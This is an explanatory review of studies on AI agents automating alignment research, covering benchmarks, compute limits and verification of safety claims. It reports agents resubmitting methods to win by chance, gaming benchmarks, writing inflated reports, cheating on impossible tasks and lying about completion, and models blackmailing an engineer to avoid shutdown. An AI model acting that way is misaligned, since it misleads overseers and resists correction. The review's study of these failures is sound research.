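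Three to five benchmarks, or standard tests, measured each failure. For each benchmark, the evaluator calculated how much of the gap between the untrained model and a perfect score the method had closed:

closed = (score − baseline)/(1 − baseline)

It then combined these fractions using a geometric mean, which multiplies n numbers together and takes the nth root. Suppose a method closes 40% of the gap on two benchmarks and 5% on a third. The ordinary average is 28%, but the geometric mean is 20%, and it would be zero if the third benchmark had not improved. An agent therefore could not get a good score by fixing one benchmark and ignoring the others.

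Other rules were meant to block shortcuts. The agents never saw the test questions, and they could not train the model on benchmark data or on answers from a more capable model. Before each training run, an agent had to describe its method in a short paper, and a monitoring model compared the paper with the code. The evaluator also disqualified any method that clearly damaged the model's knowledge, mathematical ability or ability to follow instructions.

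For all ten failures, the top-scoring method also improved the model's results on a benchmark that the agents did not know about. The selected methods still helped when Chen and colleagues applied them to models 1.8 to 4.7 times as large. The methods also reduced bad behaviour in almost all audits, in which another model invents new scenarios and tries to provoke the failure in conversation. These results are better evidence of a real change in behaviour than the April study's score, because the agents could not tune their methods to these tests.

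But the improvements were often partial. The best method for sycophancy closed only 26% of the gap to a perfect score. In three-turn audits, the average rating for deception fell from 7.5 to 5.7, where 10 is the worst, while the rating for prompt injection fell from 8.7 to 2.1. For both failures, a method from the middle of the leaderboard did about as well in the audits as the winner. Chen and colleagues audited only four methods per failure, so they don't conclude that the later part of the search was wasted.

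However, the retrained models became worse at following detailed instructions in all ten cases, by about 10 to 12 percentage points in five of them. They still passed the check on abilities because it used only 200 test prompts and could reliably detect only drops of more than about 11 to 13 points. A developer would probably want to investigate such a loss before accepting it in a product.

The agents sometimes broke the rules in this study too. A monitor flagged 39 of the 1,601 methods (2.4%), most of them because an agent had resubmitted an unchanged method, hoping to get a higher score by chance. None of the 39 was among the study's reported results.

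### The comparison with human researchers

Chen and colleagues also collected 30 ideas from 28 people who had worked on technical AI safety for two and a half years on average. Each person had written a paper on at least one of the ten failures, and had up to eight hours to work out a training method in detail. The ideas covered seven of the ten failures, and on all seven the agents' best method scored higher than the best human idea. The agents took 6.4 hours on average to overtake it.

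The agents had an advantage over the researchers because they saw their score on each benchmark and could try again. The researchers submitted a written plan and never saw a result, so they could not fix a mistake or adjust a setting. Feedback matters a great deal when scores are combined with a geometric mean, because an otherwise good plan scores zero if it fails to improve one benchmark. On three of the seven failures, no human idea both scored above zero and passed the check on abilities. A researcher who had seen which benchmark a plan failed on might have fixed the problem in an afternoon.

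The agents' figure is also the best of about 150 scored methods, and the best of many noisy scores is usually too high. If all 150 methods were equally good and each score had a random error with a standard deviation of 2 points, the top score would on average be about 5 points above the true value. Each team's search tested far more methods than the handful of human ideas used for comparison, so it had far more chances of producing a high score by luck.

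For these reasons, Chen and colleagues don't treat the result as a direct comparison either. They see it as support for dividing the work, with agents searching through far more methods than people could. The agents cost about $4 an hour in model use, while the study paid its researchers $150 an hour.

The human ideas did not help much as starting points. The 30 searches that each began from one human idea reached scores similar to those of the 30 in which the agents chose their own direction. In a separate test on jailbreaks, giving five agents five different human ideas made their early methods more varied, but the difference disappeared after about 20 methods, and the final score was no better.

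This seems to conflict with the April study, where different starting directions helped. The difference may be that the August problems already had a large literature. Each team began with a survey of earlier work, and the human researchers drew on much of the same work for their ideas. For deception, the best human idea and the best agent method both centered on training the model to give the same answer under pressure as when asked plainly. Agents also tended to settle on the dominant approach in the literature, and 98% of the sycophancy methods used versions of one technique. Starting directions may matter more on problems where nobody has yet found a good approach.

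### Retraining a more capable model

One part of the August study comes close to the bootstrapping plan, in which each generation of AI helps to align the next. Claude Sonnet 5 worked on an early, partly trained version of Claude Opus 4.8, a slightly more capable model. Sonnet 5 could create training data but not new training methods, and it had to improve Opus's behaviour on all ten failures at once.

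After about 60 hours and more than 50 attempts, the retrained model scored 65% in an audit covering the ten failures. The released version of Opus 4.8, which had been through all of Anthropic's alignment training, scored 72%. The agent's best dataset had only about 2,400 examples, whereas published training recipes for other models use hundreds of thousands or more.

This is an impressive result for a small amount of data, but the 65% and the 72% are not quite comparable. The agent spent 60 hours improving its score on this audit, while Anthropic's training had to prepare the released model for everything its users might do. The early version had also received some training relevant to alignment. The audit measured only the ten failures, so it cannot show whether the agent's version was nearly as safe overall.

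### Open research questions

In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) tested agents without an automatic score, using a method they call shadow evaluation. They gave an agent the main question of a good paper that was not yet public, so the agent could not look up the answer. That paper's authors, who had spent months on the same question, then graded what the agent wrote.

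The researchers used two papers submitted to NeurIPS, a leading AI conference. One, co-written by researchers at the UK's AI Security Institute, studied the personas that language models adopt and how to control them. The other studied how to detect when a model that makes predictions from tables of data is given data unlike its training data. An agent running on Claude Opus 4.8 had six days for each question, with $3,000 for model use and additional money for computing.

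The agents did all the engineering. They surveyed the literature, fixed broken computing environments, ran hundreds of experiments and wrote complete papers. This surprised the team's collaborators, since nine of the eleven who answered had predicted that the agents would get stuck on errors.

But the original authors rejected both papers. On NeurIPS's scale of 1 to 6, they gave the personas paper a 2 and the other a 1. They criticised the choice of data and experiments and found the writing hard to follow. The papers also exceeded the nine-page limit, so NeurIPS would have rejected them without review.

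The agents' first hypotheses were reasonable and resembled the authors' own early ideas, but the agents dropped the most ambitious ones after small tests that could not have shown whether they were right. The personas agent planned to spend 36 to 48 hours exploring three methods, but it chose one after five hours and never tried the others. The other agent rejected six approaches in its first 14 hours. With about 110 hours left, it decided to write a paper arguing that no detector of the kind it was looking for could work. Viet Nguyen, one of the original authors, objected that a few failed attempts could not support such a broad conclusion.

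Feedback did not correct these mistakes. The agents could request reviews from other AI models, which noticed many of the same flaws as the human graders. In about fifteen rounds of revision, the agents' own reviewing model never recommended accepting a paper. The agents needed to redesign the study, but instead they added qualifications and narrowed their claims. They also stopped with more than half of their model budget unspent, so a larger budget would probably not have helped.

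The work had some value. The personas agent found that training a model on only the style of misaligned answers did not make it broadly misaligned. One of the original authors found this result interesting, and it bears on the insecure-code experiment by Betley and colleagues. The agents also reported their results honestly and dropped attractive claims when the evidence went against them.

Two papers are a very small sample, and the graders knew that an AI had written them. The graders may also have preferred their own approach to the question. Several members of the core team are known for doubting that AI will soon improve itself rapidly, and they acknowledge that this could have affected the design. To check whether the model or its software caused the mistakes, the team repeated the second project with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. It found better data but made most of the same mistakes, and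 it used up its $3,000 in just over two days, before properly testing its best idea.

### Inventing a training method

A test by the research group Epoch AI shows that an automatic score does not guarantee success. *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) describes how two models tried to invent a training method as good as one from a recent paper that neither had seen. In the human-designed method, a model teaches itself from its earlier mistakes. Each agent had 3,000 hours of computing on a single chip, or the equivalent, and no internet access.

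GPT-5.6 Sol's method achieved 35% of the human method's improvement on a generous reading, but 15% after adjusting for how much it slowed training. The model also seems to have borrowed from earlier methods it had access to. Claude Fable 5's method did not improve performance. According to Kirgis and colleagues, Anthropic had deliberately limited that model's abilities in frontier AI research. Its result may therefore be weak evidence of what Anthropic's models could do without those limits.

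Both models repeated nearly identical training runs until one scored better by chance, then wrote reports that made their methods sound newer and more effective than they were. Owen and Bye had to check every result themselves. If agents routinely write such reports, people will have to spend some of the time saved on experiments checking the results.

Newer models released before Epoch AI finished the test already knew the human method from their training data, but they still did not match its results. GPT-6 Astra scored highest by partly rebuilding the method from memory, while Claude Fable 5.1 tried the method and gave up after several experiments gave negative results. The difficulty therefore lay both in having a good idea and in getting it to work.

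### What separates the successes from the failures

| Test | What the agents had to do | Feedback while working | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wen and colleagues | Train a strong model using a weak model's labels | Automatic score; training runs of under two hours | PGR of 0.97, against 0.23 for earlier methods |
| Chen and colleagues | Reduce ten known failures in small models | Automatic score; training runs of about 30 minutes | Better than the untrained model on all ten unseen benchmarks |
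| Owen and Bye | Match a recent human invention | Automatic score | 15% of the human method's gain for one model, no gain for the other |
| Kirgis and colleagues | Answer an open question in a paper | Written reviews by AI models | Ratings of 2 and 1 out of 6 |

The agents did best when they could try many methods quickly and compare the scores. This partly makes up for poor judgement. An agent that drops a good idea too early on a 30-minute task loses little, because it or another agent may return to the idea later and see from the leaderboard that it works. The agents that wrote papers made the same kind of mistake, but they had nothing like a leaderboard to show them which abandoned idea deserved another try. An open question is a fuzzy task, and even experts may disagree about what counts as success.

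The standard of success also differed. In the August study, Chen and colleagues picked models with plenty of room for improvement and counted any clear gain over the untrained model as a success. Epoch AI's agents started from a strong existing method and had to match an invention good enough to publish. That invention was selected from a great many human attempts, most of them unreported, so a typical researcher with the same computing budget might well have failed too. The August study compared the best of 150 agent methods with single attempts by people, so the two comparisons were biased in nearly opposite directions.

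The four tests used different models, problems and budgets, so they do not isolate the effect of having a score. Newer agents have also since overtaken those in the two outside tests. A cleaner experiment would give the same agents the same problem twice, once with an automatic score and once without. Still, agents misjudged what a failed experiment meant in both outside tests, which suggests that this weakness is not specific to one set-up.

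### Designing the tests

Wen and colleagues conclude that designing evaluations is replacing proposing and carrying out ideas as the main bottleneck in alignment research. If agents can improve almost any score people give them, progress depends on finding scores worth improving.

The August study by Chen and colleagues has the best evidence for this. One team of agents worked on prompt injection with a single benchmark instead of several. Its best method closed 71% of the gap on that benchmark. On two other prompt-injection benchmarks, the method closed 2% of one gap and widened the other by 12%. The agents had worked just as hard, but their method improved results on one test without improving resistance to prompt injection more generally.

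A larger version of the experiment, on jailbreaks, had a similar result. Three teams each improved the score on a different benchmark, but the average change on the benchmarks they had not worked on was close to zero. Many methods also raised the score by making the model refuse harmless requests. Those methods were rejected only because the researchers had included a separate check.

Choosing such checks was a large part of people's work in both studies. Wen and colleagues put "substantial effort" into making their datasets hard to exploit, but the agents still found ways to exploit them. Chen and colleagues read about 25 raw examples and 25 model responses for each benchmark before accepting it. This work comes at the start of the research cycle, so the whole projects took longer than the 48 hours or five days that the agents took. Agents may learn to do more of this work, and Chen and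 colleagues suggest building a tool that turns a few examples of a new failure into a full evaluation.

That would still require someone to notice the failure. Some dangerous behaviour may be too rare in today's models for anyone to have built a benchmark for it, and may become common only in more capable models. Other failures may appear only after a model has worked on its own for days. Agents could not test hundreds of remedies for such a failure in a weekend, even with a reliable way to score them, because each test would require long and expensive experiments.

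## Would experiments and computing power be the limit?

Computing power probably wouldn't limit most of today's alignment research, because much of it uses small models or only queries existing ones. It could limit research on frontier models (the most capable at any given time), which need far more chips and take months to train. Researchers disagree about the extent to which better ideas can make up for fewer experiments, and the main attempt to measure this produced two opposite answers.

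### What experiments need

Different kinds of alignment research need very different amounts of computing power:

| Kind of research | Example | Computing power needed |
|---|---|---|
| Theory | An argument about how later generations of agents will err | Almost none |
| Evaluating existing models | Asking a chat model what it would do as ruler of the world | Enough to run the model |
| Training small models | Chen and colleagues' search for ways to reduce ten known failures | About 30 minutes on one chip per method |
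| Retraining a highly capable model | Sonnet 5's work on an early version of Opus 4.8 | Much more, but no new model from scratch |
| Changing a frontier model's training from the start | Removing dangerous material from the data it first learns from | A full training run |

Even theoretical research uses some computing power when AI agents do it, because the agents run on chips. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) therefore treats computing power for agents and for experiments as separate possible limits. By mid-August 2026, the median researcher at OpenAI was using more than $600 worth of AI agents a day at customer prices, according to OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026). A company with a fixed number of chips has to choose between running more agents and running more of the experiments they propose.

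Experiments also take time. Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026), in *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?*, report that frontier training runs can take three months or more. If each test of a method needs such a run, researchers can learn from at most four rounds of testing a year, however many agents they have. With 30-minute runs, they can complete 48 rounds a day. Researchers can avoid the wait by continuing to improve the same model after its main training run. Much alignment research already does this, including Sonnet 5's work on Opus.

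Access to the right model can limit research even when chips are plentiful. Researchers outside a company can usually query its models but not inspect their internals, and they may not be able to use the newest models at all. For *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions*, Field, Douglas and Krueger (2026) asked 25 researchers whether companies would release models that could substantially speed up AI research. Of the 20 who gave a clear answer, half expected companies to keep such models to themselves, and a fifth expected a public release.

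Researchers inside a company can lose access to its models too. In August 2026, OpenAI found early evidence that its Astra model might have critical hacking abilities, so it allowed staff to run the model only in more secure environments. Within a week, computing power for training and experiments on models of that class fell by 59%. OpenAI reports that extra work on other models used about 85% of the computing power this freed.

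Finally, some alignment questions need human participants, such as whether people notice when a model misleads them. Adding more AI agents can't make a participant's session go faster, but researchers can run many sessions at once if they find enough suitable people. Ordinary users are easier to find than specialists like the 28 safety researchers in Chen and colleagues' study. It is unclear how much alignment research depends on such studies.

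### Can more ideas replace computing power?

Researchers with few chips can design their experiments more carefully, run smaller ones and stop the unpromising ones early, but they eventually have to test whether an idea works at full size. The dispute is over how easily labour can replace computing power, which is measured by the elasticity of substitution (σ) between them. If σ is above 1, adding much more AI labour could keep speeding up research on the same chips, but if it is below 1, the speed-up has a limit.

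Whitfill and Wu estimated σ from 27 annual observations of OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024. They assumed that each company chose the cheapest mix of researchers and computing power for the research it wanted to do. Computing power became much cheaper relative to researchers' pay over this period, so the changes in the companies' mix show how easily they could replace researchers with computing power.

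In the first version of the model, which counts raw computing power, σ is 2.58, so labour and computing power are strong substitutes. In the second version, which counts how many experiments a company could run at close to the size of its largest models, σ is −0.10. The model doesn't allow negative values, but the estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero, and a value of zero would make labour and large experiments strict complements.

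A hypothetical example shows how the same purchases can support both answers. Suppose the price of computing power falls to a tenth while pay stays the same, and a company responds by using 100 times as much computing power for research with the same staff. The ratio of computing power to labour has risen 100-fold after a tenfold fall in relative price, so σ is 2 (100 = 10²). But suppose the company's largest model now also takes 100 times as much computing power to train. The company can then run only as many near-frontier experiments as before, and each costs ten times as much. It has not cut back on these experiments despite the higher price, which implies that σ is 0.

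The answer therefore depends on whether useful experiments have to grow along with the largest models. Whitfill and Wu do not choose between the two versions. The first version has better data, but if it were correct, adjusting for the size of the largest models should not have changed the result.

The data are also poor. The economists did not know how much computing power most companies used for research, so they assumed it was always a third of the amount used for training, based on a 2024 news report about OpenAI. Under that assumption, the number of near-frontier experiments a company can run never changes, so the second estimate reflects only how staff numbers changed with prices and model size. Whitfill and Wu warn that it could be badly wrong. The first estimate is also uncertain, because it falls to 0.89 when they calculate the price of computing power differently, which would make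 the two inputs weak complements.

### The case against a hard limit

Tom Davidson answered a similar argument a few months earlier, in Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025). Some sceptics had used a σ of about 0.7, taken from estimates for American manufacturing. If labour and computing power matter equally at the start, that value implies that without more chips, AI software could never improve more than about six times faster than today, even with unlimited superintelligent researchers. Davidson finds a ceiling below ten times today's pace implausible. He thinks σ is probably between 0.83 and 1, which would put the ceiling at about 30 times or higher.

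One of his reasons is that the manufacturing estimates come from factories where the ratio of labour to equipment varied only about twofold, whereas AI could multiply research labour many thousands of times. The estimates also measure only the effect of adding workers, not of making them smarter or faster. In a survey he cites, eight AI researchers guessed how much faster AI progress would be if all of a company's researchers were as good as its best one instead of its median one. Their median guess was six times faster.

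Davidson also argues that research depends on how many experiments can be run, and more efficient algorithms let the same chips run more of them. A sceptic could reply that only near-frontier experiments count, as in Whitfill and Wu's second version. But the number of near-frontier experiments the world could run has fallen over the past decade, because the largest training runs have grown much faster than the supply of chips. Davidson says algorithms should have improved more slowly if those experiments were essential, and they did not.

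This is a good argument against a σ close to zero, but it assumes that we can separate better algorithms from bigger training runs. Chan and colleagues point out that the transformer, the design behind today's language models, helps far more in large runs than in small ones. Some of the progress that researchers attribute to algorithms may therefore have depended on growth in computing power. They call the evidence on this limit mixed. Davidson was also uncertain, giving a 10–40% chance that better software alone could be worth 100,000 times as much training compute within a year.

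AI companies and their critics also disagree about how many times faster labour would have to be to double the pace of AI progress. Redwood Research guesses about 5 times, and a model by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, suggests about 8. Anthropic's estimate was roughly ten times the speed-up it had observed, or about 40 times. If σ were exactly 1, these figures would mean that labour accounts for 43%, 33% or 19% of progress, respectively, and computing power for most or all of the rest.

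A better test would be to give randomly chosen researchers more computing power and compare what they achieve with what other researchers achieve. Whitfill and Wu plan to run randomised trials to measure σ.

### What AI researchers expect

Computing power came up as a limit in 11 of the 25 interviews by Field and colleagues, more often than any other limit. Data came up in five. Some of those 11 interviewees saw computing power as an engineering problem that more investment would solve, while others thought physical limits could prevent explosive progress.

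The interviewers asked an open question about what might hold AI back, so a researcher who did not mention computing power may still have thought it mattered. The sample was not random. The team invited 182 people, and ten of the 25 participants came through personal contacts and recommendations. The interviews took place in August and September 2025, before agents did most of the coding at AI companies, and were about AI research in general, not alignment.

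More participants (15) distinguished between coming up with research ideas and carrying them out, and they often expected coming up with ideas to be harder to automate. Two thought the hard part was telling good ideas from bad ones, since AI can already produce plenty of both. A shortage of computing power makes that skill more valuable.

### Choosing 50 experiments from 1,000

Suppose 100 agents propose 1,000 experiments a week, but the team's chips can run only 50. Suppose also that one proposal in 20 would lead to an important result. If the team chose at random, it would run 2.5 important experiments a week on average.

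Now suppose a person or an AI model screens the proposals first. The screen passes 80% of the important ones but also 20% of the others, which leaves 40 important proposals and 190 unimportant ones. If the team runs 50 of these 230 at random, about nine will be important. The table compares some ways to improve on this.

| Set-up | Important experiments run per week |
|---|---|
| No screen | 2.5 |
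| Screen | 8.7 |
| Screen and twice as many agents | 8.7 |
| Screen and twice as many chips | 17.4 |
| Better screen, which passes only 5% of unimportant proposals | 22.9 |

Doubling the number of agents doesn't help here, because it doubles both the good and the bad proposals. If the screen could also rank the proposals it passes, extra agents would help somewhat, because the team could be pickier with more proposals to choose from. But improving the screen helps more than doubling the number of chips.

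The team could also use small experiments as the screen. If a small version of each experiment took 1% of the computing power of the full one, testing all 1,000 proposals would use the capacity for ten full experiments and leave 40. If the small tests were as accurate as the better screen, about 18 of those 40 would be important, twice as many as with the original screen and the same number of chips.

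AI models are getting better at making such choices, though the evidence is limited. Anthropic collected 129 moments when one of its researchers, working with Claude, took a research session in an unhelpful direction. It then asked different models what they would have done next. Another copy of Claude, which could see how the session turned out, compared each suggestion with what the researcher did. It preferred the suggestion 51% of the time when it came from the best model of November 2025, and 64% of the time when it came from the best model of April 2026. Anthropic had picked moments when the researcher chose badly, so this doesn't show that the model has better judgement overall. In the study by Kirgis and colleagues, agents also abandoned promising ideas after tests that were too small to be informative.

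Agents can also reduce the computing power that experiments need. Anthropic asks new models to speed up code that trains a small AI model without changing what the code does. Claude Opus 4 made the code about 3 times faster in May 2025, and Claude Mythos Preview made it about 52 times faster in April 2026. A skilled researcher would need four to eight hours to make it four times faster. The gains would be much smaller for code that engineers have already optimised, but these results show that labour can sometimes replace chips directly.

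OpenAI reports that the number of experiments per researcher reached a record in August 2026. Coding agents may have contributed, but the company's computing power also grew substantially, so the figure can't show which mattered more. The company expects computing power to become a more important limit as other bottlenecks ease.

### Do results from small models carry over?

Small experiments save computing power only if their results also hold for large models. Chan and colleagues note that developers can already extrapolate some results from very small training runs, and that better methods of extrapolation may be possible. If they are, a team could keep learning from small experiments as the largest models grew.

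But the most valuable discoveries may be the hardest to make by testing on small models. Josephson (2025) reports in *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities?* that the algorithmic improvements that help large models most also take the most computing power to find and confirm. A team that tested only small models might have discarded the transformer, because its advantage at that scale is fairly small.

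The evidence is mixed on whether alignment methods carry over from small models to larger ones. Chen and colleagues' methods carried over to somewhat larger models, but one of Wen and colleagues' methods did not carry over to a commercial model. It would be sensible to use small models for most of the search and save some large experiments for the methods that do well. This works less well for failures that small models don't have. For example, a model that can't plan a deception is of little use for testing a method meant to prevent deception.

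### Alignment and capabilities research

If computing power limits capabilities research more than alignment research, automation could help alignment catch up. *Will we get automated alignment research before an AI Takeoff?* describes a hopeful scenario in which AI helps solve key problems in alignment theory and interpretability in 2030. In this scenario, capabilities research still depends mostly on adding chips, so it speeds up only in 2032, after researchers have solved the most important safety problems.

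There is some support for this, since theory and small-model studies need few chips. But alignment researchers may run small experiments partly because they can't get the chips for large ones, a problem OpenAI's Superalignment team complained about. The small scale of today's research therefore doesn't show how much computing power alignment research could use well. Capabilities research also includes work that needs little computing power and that agents can speed up, such as making training code faster.

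Companies have a lot of computing power and decide how much of it goes to alignment. Epoch AI estimates that at the end of 2025 OpenAI had the equivalent of about 1.7 million H100s, a widely used Nvidia AI chip. A company with a million could do dozens of training runs the size of GPT-4's at once. OpenAI used about half of its computing power that year for research and training and half to serve customers. Even 1% of the total would be about 17,000 chips, which is a lot for studies that need one chip for half an hour.

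Alignment teams compete for those chips with capabilities researchers and paying customers. In ten of Field and colleagues' interviews, researchers raised the trade-off between using chips for research and using them to serve the public. One thought that $100,000 of computing power might do as much research as $1 million in researchers' salaries. If so, companies would have a strong reason to move chips from customers to research, but not necessarily to alignment research.

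Companies could promise alignment teams a fixed share of computing power, but OpenAI reportedly did not keep its 2023 promise. Governments could instead require a minimum. *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* (2026) cites a proposal by Bengio and others that companies spend at least a third of their AI research budgets on safety and ethical use. Such a rule would be hard to enforce. Cloud providers can see whether a customer is training or running a model, but it is harder to tell whether an experiment is for safety or capabilities, and many experiments help with both.

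## Can the results be verified?

Researchers can verify many alignment results roughly as well as scientists verify results in other experimental fields. It is much harder to verify the judgement those results are meant to support, that a new AI system is safe to deploy. Mistakes in that judgement could be harder to catch when AI agents do the research, even if the agents work in good faith, and the proposed remedies are mostly untested on such questions.

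### What a computer can check

Formal proofs are the easiest results to verify because they are written in a language so precise that a program can check them. The program accepts a proof only if every step follows from the axioms or earlier steps by a fixed rule, regardless of who wrote it or how many failed attempts came before it. A person only has to read the statement it proves and decide whether it is the one they wanted.

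AI agents already do such work on a large scale. In *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026), Anthropic reports that Claude wrote machine-checkable proofs of security properties for 123 open-source software libraries, in some cases after fixing bugs it had found. Proofs like these used to take experts years, and verifying one operating system kernel, seL4, took 20 person-years.

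A proof guarantees only what its statement covers. One of the new proofs shows that certain test programs for the RISC-V family of processors cannot crash with a memory error on any input up to a set size. The programs could still fail on larger inputs or because of other kinds of error. For alignment, the first difficulty is writing the statement to be proved. Nobody has found a way to express "this model is not pursuing a hidden goal" as a mathematical claim about the billions of numbers that make up a neural network, so a proof checker cannot be used to verify it.

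### Studying stand-ins

AI capabilities researchers can usually measure what they want to improve. They train a model, test it on a benchmark, change the training and test again. Alignment researchers want to know how a model will behave when it has the power to do serious harm, but they can't safely give it that power to find out. They rely instead on indirect evidence, such as honesty tests, signals inside the network, or the behavior of weaker models deliberately trained to misbehave. Someone then has to judge how much each result reveals about what a model would do with that power.

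In the August study by Chen and colleagues, agents reduced ten known failures. Anthropic acknowledges in its summary that the study's automated audits are only proxies for real-world misalignment. The study also did not test whether the improvements would survive extensive further training on other tasks, which a commercial model might well receive.

Bowkis and colleagues at the AI Security Institute start their argument from this gap between stand-ins and the real thing. Judging what a stand-in shows is a fuzzy task, one without clear criteria of success. Some fuzzy tasks cause no difficulty. Almost anyone can tell whether a picture contains a bus, even though few people could write down a rule for it. The dangerous ones are those that people systematically misjudge, because asking more people, or training an agent on their answers, repeats the mistake. Nineteenth-century physicists, for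 example, widely believed in the aether, a medium supposed to carry light waves, though they had little evidence for it.

Tasks that look clear-cut also contain fuzzy decisions. An agent that searches for misbehaviour in another model has to choose which behaviours to look for, how to build the scenarios, how to interpret the model's actions and how to present the results. A commenter on Leike's post *Alignment is not solved* makes the same point about writing code, where an agent decides what to plot and which patterns to mention. People therefore can't separate out all the fuzzy decisions and check only those. Many of the decisions probably don't affect the result, but finding the ones that do takes some checking.

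The most important fuzzy task is the overall safety assessment, the combined judgement of how likely a system is to be safe. Developers already write assessments of this kind. Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) contains an assessment of the model's alignment and a separate "holistic assessment" of the risk of losing control of the model, with a section on its key assumptions. Listing the assumptions lets a reader ask how much of the evidence would no longer hold if each one were false.

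### How false claims get through

A good checker can still pass more false claims than true ones. Suppose agents make 1,000 claims about how to make models safer, and 5% of the claims are true. If a checker passes 90% of the true claims and 10% of the false ones, it passes 45 of the 50 true claims and 95 of the 950 false ones. Only 45 of the 140 claims that pass (32%) are then true.

These numbers are invented, but they make it easy to compare possible changes:

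| Set-up | True claims that pass | False claims that pass | Share of passing claims that are true |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original example | 45 | 95 | 32% |
| Half of all claims are true | 450 | 50 | 90% |
| A second check, with independent errors | 40.5 | 9.5 | 81% |
| A second check that makes the same errors | 45 | 95 | 32% |
| False claims pass half the time | 45 | 475 | 9% |

Better agents would help a great deal, because the same checker is far more useful when more of the claims it checks are true. A second check would also help, and it would take fairly little work because it only has to cover the 140 claims that passed the first. But it adds nothing if the second checker misses the same errors, which could easily happen if both checkers are copies of one AI model, or different models that learned from much the same data.

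The last row shows what could happen if agents learn to satisfy the checker. When developers train agents on human approval, a false claim that reviewers accept earns the same reward as a true one, so the remaining errors will tend to be ones reviewers don't notice. Human scientists also want to persuade their reviewers, but Bowkis and colleagues argue that this pressure is stronger in research done by AI.

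Agents may also make mistakes that people would not think to look for. Bowkis and colleagues imagine an agent that writes a test for scheming and names the file "scheming_test.py", which reveals the test's purpose to the model. The mistake is easy to correct, but a reviewer who would never make it might not check for it. Bowkis and colleagues also expect that the volume of research will put reviewers under time pressure and that people will be unable to follow some arguments at all.

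The evidence for this part of Bowkis and colleagues' argument is mixed. They cite developers' own tests, in which Claude Opus 4.7 tried to cheat on 45% of impossible coding tasks and GPT-5.5 lied about having completed such a task in 29% of samples. These results show that models sometimes produce misleading work, especially when a task is hard. But the developers caught these cases, and Bowkis and colleagues accept that many such errors are still relatively easy to catch. The claim that errors will become harder to catch as agents take on harder tasks is a prediction, though a reasonable one.

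### Ten papers that share an assumption

An assessment can be badly wrong even if every paper it relies on is sound. Bowkis and colleagues give the example of ten papers that each provide evidence that the next model is not scheming. Suppose the odds that the model is safe start out even and each paper doubles them. If the papers are independent, the odds rise to 2^10, or 1,024 to 1, a probability of 99.9%.

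Now suppose that all ten papers rest on one assumption, such as a particular theory of how a model's persona shapes its behaviour, and that this assumption has a 20% chance of being false. If it is false, the papers show nothing and the odds are still even. The probability that the model is safe is then

0.8 × 0.999 + 0.2 × 0.5 ≈ 0.90

The chance that the model is scheming has risen from about 0.1% to about 10%, a hundredfold difference, although no individual paper has changed.

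This calculation is simplified. It treats the papers as worthless if the assumption is false, but they could instead be misleading, which would push the probability below 90%. It also keeps the chance of a false assumption at 20% after ten favourable results, although those results could change that estimate. Real papers would share several assumptions to different degrees.

In this example, ten more papers that rely on the same assumption would raise the probability only from 89.9% to 90.0%. Testing the assumption and reducing the chance that it is false to 5% would raise the probability to about 97%. Agents that can write ten papers overnight therefore add little to a safety assessment unless some of those papers could reveal that the others are wrong.

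People can spot some shared assumptions easily, for instance when two papers use the same interpretability technique. Assumptions that come from the agents' common training or the reviewers' shared biases are harder to spot. The connections can also change suddenly. If a new model learned to influence its own training, every study that had ruled this out would become unreliable. Bowkis and colleagues suggest drawing networks of how pieces of evidence depend on one another, as engineers sometimes do in safety cases for other technologies, but such a network can include only the connections that someone has thought of.

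Evidence from a few decisive papers would be easier to combine correctly into an assessment. But if an agent selects those papers from a much larger collection, people have to trust its judgement about which ones matter.

### Learning from mistakes

Scientists have usually corrected errors of judgement because someone eventually ran an experiment that exposed them. For example, Michelson and Morley's 1887 experiment and Einstein's 1905 theory of relativity led physicists to give up the aether. This works well where ideas are easy to test, as in physics, and less well in fields such as psychology.

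Bowkis and colleagues argue that an overall safety assessment lacks even this protection. If the assessment is too optimistic, the developer may discover the mistake only after deploying a misaligned system, which could be catastrophic. They distinguish this from failing to find a way to align the system, where the developer at least knows that it has failed. Because the developer may not get a second chance, agents would have to make these judgements reliably the first time.

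This premise applies most strongly to systems that could do irreversible damage. Today's models misbehave, and developers learn from it. In 2025, for example, Anthropic found that AI models from several companies sometimes blackmailed an engineer in a fictional scenario to avoid being shut down. The company then spent months finding out why its own models did this and how to stop it. That work is a useful test of how well researchers can verify a fix while mistakes can still be corrected.

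### When a better score misleads

*Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) describes several attempts to fix the problem, mostly in experiments on Claude Sonnet 4. The test put the model in fictional dilemmas where it could reach its goal by blackmailing someone, sabotaging research or framing someone for a crime. The original model chose these harmful actions 22% of the time on average.

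The researchers first trained the model on about 10,000 examples of an AI resisting the temptation in similar dilemmas, but this only reduced the rate to 15%. They then trained it on examples in which the AI also explained its ethical reasoning, and the rate fell to about 3%. With nearly three times as much of this data, it fell to about 1%.

By that measure, training on dilemmas like those in the test almost solved the problem, but it did not reduce misalignment in separate automated audits, which covered other situations. Kutasov and colleagues call such training risky because it makes misalignment harder to detect without removing much of it. Claude Sonnet 4.5, which Anthropic trained partly in this way, almost never blackmailed anyone in the test, but it still misbehaved in unfamiliar situations far more often than the later Claude Opus 4.5.

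The researchers got better results by training the model on conversations in which a user faces an ethical dilemma and the AI gives thoughtful advice. These conversations were quite unlike the test, where the AI itself has to act, but they reduced misbehaviour on the test by the same amount with about one twenty-eighth of the data. This model also did better in the audits. Training on documents about Claude's constitution (Anthropic's statement of how Claude should act) and on stories about well-behaved AIs helped too.

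The researchers could tell the two remedies apart only because they had a second measure that neither remedy had targeted. Such a measure soon stops being independent if people use it to choose between methods. An agent that tries hundreds of methods and keeps the one with the best audit score is optimising for the audit, so someone has to design a new one. Replacing audits is manageable for a team that runs a few experiments a month, but much harder for one whose agents run hundreds in a weekend.

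Kutasov and colleagues don't claim that even the better remedy would stop a model from learning to cheat if its training rewarded cheating. *Shallow Beliefs* (2026) reports that fine-tuning on synthetic documents, one of the methods they used, does not protect a model against the broader misalignment that can follow from learning to cheat. Kutasov and colleagues also say that their audits cannot yet rule out situations in which Claude would choose to do something catastrophic.

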